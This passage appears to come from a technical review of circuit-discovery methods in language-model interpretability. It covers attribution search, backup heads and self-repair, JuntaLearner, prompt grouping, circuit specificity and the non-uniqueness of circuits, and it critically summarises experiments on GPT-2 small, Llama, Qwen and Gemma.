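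Ranking components by their individual effects did much worse than either method. Van Breda and Acar started from a fully ablated model and restored components in order of their individual effect on "sin". The first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all the components to do the task.

PATCHES produced 28 circuits for eight operators, using 100 equations for each operator during the search and 400 unseen ones for testing. On the unseen equations, 13 of the 28 passed all three of the researchers' tests:

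- The circuit alone had to come within 10 percentage points of the full model.
- Ablating the circuit had to bring performance below 25%. (van Breda and Acar call this completeness, but it is a test of necessity.)
- Every remaining component had to matter.

Scores on the unseen equations were close to those from the search, so overfitting doesn't explain the 15 failures. Many of them came from the ablation method. For addition and multiplication, the correct operator was still among the model's top three choices at least 99% of the time after resample ablation of every component, because these operators are so common that the model predicts them by default. No circuit for these two operators could therefore pass the necessity test. Mean ablation worked better for most of the other operators.

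Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit can pass while behaving noticeably differently from the model. The full model ranks "log" first on 31% of the equations that need it. One circuit that passed ranks it first on 66% of them, and another never ranks it first. The first circuit passed because the test doesn't penalise circuits for scoring higher than the model, although the researchers' written definition of faithfulness uses the absolute difference and would rule it out. The second passed because its test measured only the average logit score.

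The circuits keep 40% to 78% of the components, which is too many to follow easily. Van Breda and Acar suggest that a model with a vocabulary of only about 20 symbols has to spread its computation across many components. They mapped which components each circuit uses but did not work out the algorithm that any circuit implements.

### Sampling circuits for a single prompt

Even a simple random search can help find the circuit behind a single answer. Wu and Barez found that attribution scores from a single prompt are much noisier than scores averaged over a dataset. EAP-IG's 1,000-edge circuits for individual IOI prompts recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance, while one circuit of the same size built from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the graph, to do better than choosing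 edges at random.

They also noticed that when the scores for a prompt gave a poor circuit, the scores for a paraphrase of it often gave a good one. Their best-of-N search therefore generates nine paraphrases, runs EAP-IG on all ten versions, builds a circuit from each, and keeps the one that most faithfully reproduces the model's answer to the original prompt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the chosen circuits reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, for the same score. Averaging the ten sets of scores before building a circuit did no better than using the original prompt alone, so the benefit comes from selecting the best circuit.

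Wu and Barez compare the search to a lottery, and its results call for caution because reporting only the best score inflates them, as with Khadka's best-of-sixteen runs. When there is only one prompt to explain, there is no separate data to check the result on.

Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence that the winning circuits did not win by chance. For one IOI prompt, 66 of the 500 edges appeared in all ten circuits and in the circuit for the whole dataset. This shows that the attribution scores are consistent, but it applies to the losing circuits as much as to the winner. The second test is more convincing because it doesn't reuse the faithfulness score. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun, the researchers switched off gender-related features found in the best and worst circuits. Switching off the best circuits' features reduced the bias by 0.063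 on average, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuits' features. The more faithful circuits were clearly more useful for reducing bias, but most of the starting bias of 0.542 remained.

### Carrying gradients through a chain of thought

All these methods explain a single step of the model, usually its choice of the next token. Many current models write a long chain of thought before answering, and a component may affect the answer by changing an early reasoning step. Ordinary gradients can't measure this effect because the model samples each token, and sampling is another discrete choice that can't be differentiated.

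A forum post, *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, proposes borrowing the solution from reinforcement learning. The language model itself becomes the policy, and its tokens are the actions. Let *z* be a mask over the model's edges, *H*_z the masked model, and *D* a score for the finished text, such as whether the answer is right. The policy-gradient identity then gives

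∇_z E[*D*] = E[ *D* Σₜ ∇_z log *H*_z(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ₜ₋₁) ].

One samples many chains of thought from the masked model and averages the quantity in brackets. Repeating this with all the mask values set to 0, to several values in between, and to 1 gives a version of EAP-IG for whole chains of thought. The formula is complete only if *D* depends on the text alone. The post also allows *D* to compare the masked model's probabilities with the original model's. In that case *D* itself changes with *z*, and the formula needs an extra term, E[∇_z *D*], which the post leaves out.

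The author had not implemented the method when posting it. A commenter was fairly persuaded but worried that small changes early in a long chain could have such unpredictable effects that the estimate would be useless. As a rough calculation, if *D* is about 1 and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 32. Averaging it down to 0.1 would take 100,000 sampled chains. Subtracting a baseline from *D*, as in the advantage, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

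The reply to the commenter was that no method can estimate the average effect well if the process really is chaotic. If the effects are orderly but the gradient estimate is noisy, the suggestion was that it might be better to sample many chains with the component on and many with it off, and compare the averages. That would avoid the noisy gradient, but it would require a separate set of samples for each component, which attribution methods were designed to avoid.

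Results from two methods suggest that the noise is manageable in at least some cases. Arora and colleagues trained a version of Matryoshka Attribution with policy gradients through sampled responses. Its mask covers the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, not the edges of a circuit. In two Llama models, undoing the changes to 1% or 2% of the weights largely removed one behaviour that fine-tuning had added, with little loss on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

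Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the proposal in *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, integrated policy gradient, also combines policy gradients with integrated gradients. It scores neurons or learned features by their effect on whether a chain of reasoning ends in the right answer. They tested it on models including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report that amplifying the top-ranked components improves reasoning. But the method ranks components and doesn't isolate a circuit. Amplifying a few components while the rest of the model keeps running also can't show whether those components could carry out the reasoning alone.

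## Backup components that hide each other's effects

Many of the methods described so far, including EAP and Khadka's first agent, score each component or edge by changing it alone. These scores can be badly wrong when one component's effect depends on whether another is still working, as often happens in language models.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Suppose components A and B both feed component C, whose output is 1 when the model performs the task and 0 when it fails. The effect of each ablation depends on how C combines its inputs:

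| How C combines A and B | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER (each adds half) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the OR gate, ablating either component alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0. Removing every component with a score of 0 would therefore destroy the behaviour. With the AND gate, each component gets a score of 1, as if it were responsible for the whole behaviour. Only the ADDER's scores add up to the damage from ablating both components.

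The interaction effect, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run reveals OR gates and misses AND gates, the reverse of removing one at a time.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat whole circuits as combinations of these gates. They show that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. Rewarding faithfulness and small size therefore favors leaving backups out, however good the search is. ACDC and learned masks typically keep one edge into an OR gate, while gradient estimates can miss all of its edges.

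Chen and colleagues address this by running each search in both directions, ablating components in a clean run and restoring them in a corrupted one. Edges that only ablation finds belong to AND gates, edges that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDERs. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Circuits that combined the results from both directions also varied less from run to run. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits found with learned masks, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 90. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating ordinary ones, but the combined circuits were no more faithful.

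The labels are approximate because they depend on each search's threshold for keeping an edge. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND or OR.

### Self-repair

GPT-2 small's name movers behave somewhat like inputs to an OR gate, since ablating all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But some of the backup name movers also change after the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the eight backups add directly to the logit difference in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the name movers raised this contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while the model's total logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the total fell by a further 0.57.

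Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Researchers at Google DeepMind had been trying to automate ablation with an algorithm similar to ACDC, which led them to study how a model changes under repeated ablation. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained without dropout, still compensated when they ablated an attention layer. A later attention layer often raised the logit of the model's top answer more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers warned that this complicates automated ablation, although the compensation is incomplete, so ablation still has some measurable effect.

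The MLPs' response is better described as reduced suppression than as repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a similar argument about apparent self-repair in IOI. Some heads already counteract others in the intact model, and ablating a head also reduces the opposition from the heads that counteract it. On this account, at least part of the recovery comes from that reduced opposition rather than from a dormant component becoming active. The result is the same for a search program, because ablating the head still does less damage than its own contribution would suggest.

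### Two scores for the same head

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of ablating and restoring each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Ablating it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The gap of 2.281 is also an interaction effect, here between the head and the rest of the model.

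Ranking heads by restoration creates the opposite problem. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are useful only in combination with other heads, so restoring one of them alone does almost nothing. Ablation ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, but restoration ranks only one of them that high.

Whole groups of heads can also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once it is ablated.

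The same experiments suggest that "backup" heads play several different roles. Three of the backup name movers that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to work alongside the name movers all the time. Without the name movers, the effect of another backup, head 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

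The two rankings agree more closely on some prompts than on others. Across GPT-2 small's heads, their rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Interactions were essentially absent from 99 of 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. Circuit discovery methods are often tested on such models, and one that does well on them may still fail on a real language model.

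### Testing heads again after an ablation

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method of Gong and colleagues, looks for backups to a set of primary heads supplied by the researcher. It measures each remaining head's effect twice, once with the primary heads in place and once with them ablated, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the OR example with A as the primary component, ablating B does no damage while A is in place but does 1 unit once A is gone. Ablating an irrelevant component does no damage either time, so ablating one component at a time in the intact model could not distinguish it from B.

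Given the three name movers, CoAx identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. CoAx needs only about two measurements per head, so it adds little computation.

IOI is a favourable test, though, because Wang and colleagues originally found the eight backups in much the same way. In twelve further tests on four groups of heads, CoAx's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair Gong and colleagues measured directly. CoAx also needs the primary heads to be identified first, but for a new behaviour, finding them is part of the search.

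### Witnesses

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, doesn't need a set of primary heads. It borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so removing her throw alone doesn't change the outcome. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as the cause.

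In a language model, a witness is a component downstream of the ablated ones that the researcher pins to its value on the clean prompt, so that it can't compensate. If *M* is the set of ablated components and *W* the set of witnesses, then

effect(*M*; *W*) = *m*(full) − *m*(*M* ablated, *W* pinned).

On IOI, scoring with witnesses reverses the order of the name movers and their backups. The name movers rise from 0.14 under plain scoring to 1.16, while the backups fall from 0.74 to 0.60.

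Pinning works for a backup that becomes active only after an ablation, like Billy's rock. It doesn't help with the OR gate in the table, where B is already sending its signal. Pinning B keeps the output at 1 when A is ablated, so the only way to expose the pair is to ablate both. Pinning can also hide real effects. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so pinning the name movers blocks most of their effect.

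Nobody knows in advance which components to ablate together or which to pin, so the witness-integrated set effect (WISE) averages the effect over many choices of *M* and *W*. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, which is too many to test, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth trying.

### How JuntaLearner searches

The program gives every head a score, which starts at 0, and then repeats these steps:

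1. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score, and put the *k* heads with the highest totals into *M*. This is called Gumbel-top-*k* sampling. Heads with high scores get in more often, but any head can be chosen.
2. Pick witnesses at random from the heads downstream of *M*. Depending on the setting, the program pins none, half or all of them.
3. Ablate the whole of *M* on several pairs of prompts and measure the damage.
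4. Adjust the scores so that sets which do more damage become more likely. The ablation itself is all or nothing, but the gradient comes from a smooth approximation, much as in the relaxed masks of other methods.
5. Reduce *k* once the leading heads stop changing, or once the steps allotted to that size run out.

On GPT-2 small, the set size *k* falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Starting with large sets makes it possible to find OR gates, which ablating single heads would never reveal. A random set of 20 heads includes both members of a given pair 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a set of three. Large sets also contain many irrelevant heads, which the later, smaller sets help to exclude.

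JuntaLearner ranks heads by adding up the gradients it recorded during training. The final scores would rank them poorly because JuntaLearner updates the scores with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each score's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. A head with a large effect on a few steps can therefore end up with the same score as one with a small effect on every step.

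It first divides each step's gradients by their overall size, because the gradients from large sets would otherwise dominate. It then limits each head's contribution on any step to three times that head's median, because a sudden spike may be due more to the other heads in the set than to the head itself. If the median is 0.02, for example, a gradient of 0.5 counts as 0.06.

### Results on five tasks and three models

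Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and entity tracking (recalling which object is in which box). They used GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and searched only among attention heads. These are the average circuit recognition scores, which favour small circuits, over the fifteen combinations:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
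|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The first row exaggerates JuntaLearner's lead. For each combination and metric, the researchers tried 24 to 76 JuntaLearner settings and reported the best score. They describe no comparable tuning for the other methods.

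With one fixed setting per model, JuntaLearner roughly tied with signed single-head patching, which ablates each head alone and ranks the heads by how much performance falls. This is surprising because single-head patching ignores interactions between heads. Perhaps most of the heads that matter for these tasks noticeably reduce performance when ablated alone, and few are as well hidden as 9.9. JuntaLearner was somewhat more reliable on net, where its worst result was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for single-head patching.

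The evidence that witnesses help is even weaker. Pinning all the available witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The fixed settings for all three models pin none, so any gain JuntaLearner makes with those settings comes from ablating heads in sets. The scores probably fell because pinning every downstream head blocks any effect that passes through another head, which would hide heads like the S-inhibition heads. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning all the witnesses lowered kill and faithfulness, but the best net score for each of the five tasks came from a setting that used witnesses.

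Training that started with large sets of heads and shrank them did better than training on single heads for every model and metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the clearest sign that sets matter, but each of the nine estimated improvements was smaller than one standard deviation of the estimate, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

JuntaLearner's advantage is clearest on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where its fixed setting beat every attribution method on all three metrics, averaged over the tasks. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, which has to test each of the model's 1,024 heads on every pair of prompts. JuntaLearner's training time depends on the number of training steps and sets, not on the number of heads. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching, so there is little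 reason to use JuntaLearner on them.

### Agents that cut edges in sequence

Khadka's edge-removing agent measures the model again after every cut, so it can detect that B matters once A is gone. But EAP-IG chooses the candidate edges before the agent starts, and it may leave out B's. In tests by Gong and colleagues, EAP-IG identified the IOI backups with an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. Those tests ranked heads, not edges, but they suggest that many of the backups' edges could be missing from the candidate set.

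A large cut can also remove both inputs to an OR gate at once. An action that undoes the last cut would let the agent recover, but it would use up more of the agent's 150 actions.

Even a perfect search would leave out backups, because keeping edges from both A and B gives the same faithfulness as keeping one, and the extra edge lowers the reward by 1/3000, or about 0.00033. Adding a measure of necessity, such as kill, to the reward would change this. Kill is 0 if the circuit contains only A, because B still performs the task after the circuit is ablated, and 1 if the circuit contains both. Even a weight of 0.001 on kill would outweigh the penalty for the second edge. However, the program would have to run the model a second time after each cut, and the agent might start to keep components that the model needs for every task. Using net would discourage that, but would require running the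 other tasks as well.

Nobody has trained an agent this way. Khadka's finished circuits did pass a necessity check, perhaps because circuits with hundreds of edges also contain the inputs the backups rely on. The problem would probably get worse if a better agent found circuits as small as ACDC's.

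## Faithful circuits that do not explain the task

Even a search that handled backups perfectly could return a circuit that reproduces the model's answers without showing how the model does the task. Faithfulness compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model, averaged over the prompts the researcher chose. Several experiments from 2026 show that a circuit can score well and still reveal little about the mechanism.

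### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created the problem on purpose. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts from two unrelated tasks. Half were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half were entity-binding prompts, which list what is in several boxes and then ask about one of them. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on separate prompts from each task:

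| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits fail on each other's task, so the model seems to do the two tasks in different ways. Yet the circuit found on the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Someone who saw only its scores could easily take it for a single general mechanism.

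Averaging edge scores across prompts can combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. In a dataset split evenly between arithmetic and entity-binding prompts, suppose edge X scores 1.0 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, and edge Y does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so they rank above an edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt. The search keeps X and Y, but the resulting circuit does not show that each prompt uses only one of them. Rewarding a reinforcement-learning agent for average faithfulness would also favor keeping both. Khadka's agent searched each surface variant of a task separately, which avoids mixing variants but can still mix mechanisms within one variant.

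The mixed circuit's edges fit this explanation. 28% of them are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score. The search could evidently replace more than half of the arithmetic circuit without lowering the score. One reason may be that 5% of this model's edges is roughly 50,000, easily enough to hold two mechanisms. A circuit of a few hundred edges might be too small for both.

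### One task, several circuits

Nobody would mix arithmetic with boxes by accident, but the prompts for a single task might also involve several mechanisms. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some IOI variants add a third person or use the passive voice, for example, and some entity-binding variants ask about a different box in the list. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in the same respect. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models:

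| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The IOI results are more worrying for circuit research because IOI is the field's standard test, and only 3 of its 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

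The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant. The 86 one-way pairs are weaker evidence, because a circuit found on easy prompts may lack parts that harder prompts need, while the circuit for the harder prompts contains everything the easy ones need. The researchers also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, however small. But some shortfalls were large, as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

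Edge overlap would not have predicted which circuits transfer. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

It is also unclear where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B for each group, and compared the resulting edge rankings. Treating two groups as using the same circuit when their rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6 gives about five families. Problems with a longer first number fall into a different family from problems with a longer second number. This division seems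 to matter for how well the model adds, since swapping the numbers can change its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But a cutoff of 0.4 gives a single family, and a cutoff close to 1 puts nearly every group in its own family.

### Grouping prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, data-driven circuit discovery, divides the prompts into groups first and then finds a circuit for each group. Their version works like this:

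1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising long lists of data, and group prompts whose numbers are close together.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The search itself doesn't change, so any existing method could be used in the last step, including a trained policy.

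The program split a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits from each task's groups scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other task. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every group contained both tasks and its circuit worked on both.

Grouping was much less successful within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the program mostly kept the two variants apart. The resulting circuits divided clearly by variant in four cases and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups divided in two cases. On the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently beat a random split. The researchers also had to give the program the number of variants, because it created too many groups without it.

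A more basic limitation is that the groups depend on the accuracy of the attribution scores. Wu and Barez found that scores from a single prompt are noisy. Gradients can also miss backup components entirely. Differently worded prompts may also get different scores even when the model processes them in the same way, in which case the program would sort prompts by wording. This may have happened with GPT-2 small, where two groups consisted largely of IOI prompts with letters in place of names ("Person X"), but only one of the two circuits did best on such prompts. Rai and colleagues sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and how to decide which circuit applies to a new prompt.

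### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

A circuit can also consist of components that the model uses for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

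Removing that much of a model usually does damage whichever components are chosen. The researchers therefore also ablated a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs. Their measure of necessity is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

If the full model gets everything right, and accuracy falls to 70% without the control set and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The EAP-IG circuits averaged 0.56, so they clearly mattered more than random components. The RelP circuits averaged only 0.11.

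This control is much better than a random set of edges, but a model may not always have enough components of the right type to match the circuit. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLPs. Each model has only 26 MLPs, so a circuit of 20 components would contain about 19 of them and leave seven for the control.

The test of task specificity doesn't need the control. It takes the loss of accuracy on a task when its own circuit is ablated and subtracts the average loss on the same task when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated. (The net score instead keeps the circuit fixed and compares the damage across tasks.) If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without the others', the gap is 2 points. These were the averages, along with reuse, the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

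| Units in the circuit | Method | Specificity gap | Reuse across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

On average, ablating the EAP-IG circuit for addition or IOI reduces performance on that task barely more than ablating the circuit for an unrelated task. Replacing activations with their mean gave gaps similar to those from replacing them with zero for these circuits, at 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

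The main reason is that the circuits share so many MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, half of the model's total. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which isn't specific to any task. A model without half of its MLPs would probably fail at most tasks, so damage limited to one task would be surprising.

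Circuits of whole components don't necessarily have this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched only among attention heads and got clearly positive net scores with several methods. But in this study, removing the shared components from a circuit usually didn't leave a task-specific remainder. Ablating only the components in one task's circuit that weren't in another's generally damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

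Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific, but they vary so much between prompts that they hardly describe the task. A single prompt's circuit contains about 23,000 of the roughly 229,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. At a reuse of 3.9%, only about 900 of those belong to the task's circuit. Ablating these recurring neurons still seriously impaired performance on most tasks, though it did not change accuracy on IOI. The researchers also tested features learned by sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Circuits of these features were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

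### Different methods, different circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap more than EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task. For circuits of 100 components, that is about 72 shared components and 37, respectively. If both methods were finding the task's mechanism, their circuits for that task should be similar.

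Some disagreement is to be expected, because RelP misses effects that pass through queries and keys, and here it estimated the effect of restoring components, not ablating them. But someone who has run only one of the methods can't tell from a high faithfulness score what the other would have found.

### When several circuits fit one behaviour

The two methods may disagree even though neither has made an error. In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. If two circuits both meet every criterion, no search based on those criteria can determine which one is right.

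They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. The researchers then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of such explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one explanation.

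These counts probably exaggerate the ambiguity, because some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with surplus connections added. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They learned a mask for IOI, then a second one with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. Twenty circuits found from different random starting points, without the penalty, had just 20 edges in common. ACDC's circuits also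 changed with the order in which it visited the heads in each layer.

These circuits passed a rather easy test, since they only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When the researchers trained Edge Pruning masks on the task alone, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4%. It rose to 34% when the masks had to match the model's full output distribution. The stricter score therefore removes some but not all of the ambiguity.

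The two low-overlap circuits also do not seem to be independent ways of doing the task. Removing the first circuit from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though over 90% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is removed.

The same study contains perhaps the best example of a circuit that performs a task without explaining it. It has only three edges, which run from the input to the first-layer MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The circuit picks the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts, but head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which pushes against the right answer in the intact model.

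A likely explanation is that the circuit gives the head no query or key information, so the head attends equally to every word and suppresses every name it finds. The repeated name appears twice, so it is suppressed twice as much, which leaves the other name ahead. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small solves the task differently. Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. If the edges formed only a single chain, removing one should break it completely, so they probably also affect the output through other routes.

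Exhaustive searches suggest that the ambiguity varies in severity. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads on IOI, and the smallest set that met its threshold had three heads. Five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed only two heads, and in each of them exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that could produce the answer were common when the model's confidence in the answer was low and less common when it was high.

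### Whether it matters that circuits overlap or multiply

One response is that models do work this way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that training may favour general-purpose components that many tasks can use, which could help a model handle new tasks. These shared components would then be worth studying in their own right. Chen, Jin and colleagues similarly regard each circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task, with the alternatives already active in the intact model. Their experiments show that each circuit can do the task when everything else is switched off, but the three-edge circuit shows why this doesn't establish what the model normally does.

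Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit may not need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. By this standard, several circuits would be acceptable as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change that behaviour reliably. But the comparison only works if the circuits make the same predictions on prompts that weren't used to find them.

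In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence that different-looking circuits can be equivalent. They used a task in which the model must copy a word from earlier in the text, and varied only how common the words were. ACDC found 75 circuits in five models from the open Pythia family. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, pairs of circuits found with equally common words had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39, barely above the 0.37 for pairs found with words of different frequency.

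Most of these differences did not matter. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five sets of prompts did almost as well as a full circuit. The researchers also trained small transformers to do a task in two ways, depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that finding different edges is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

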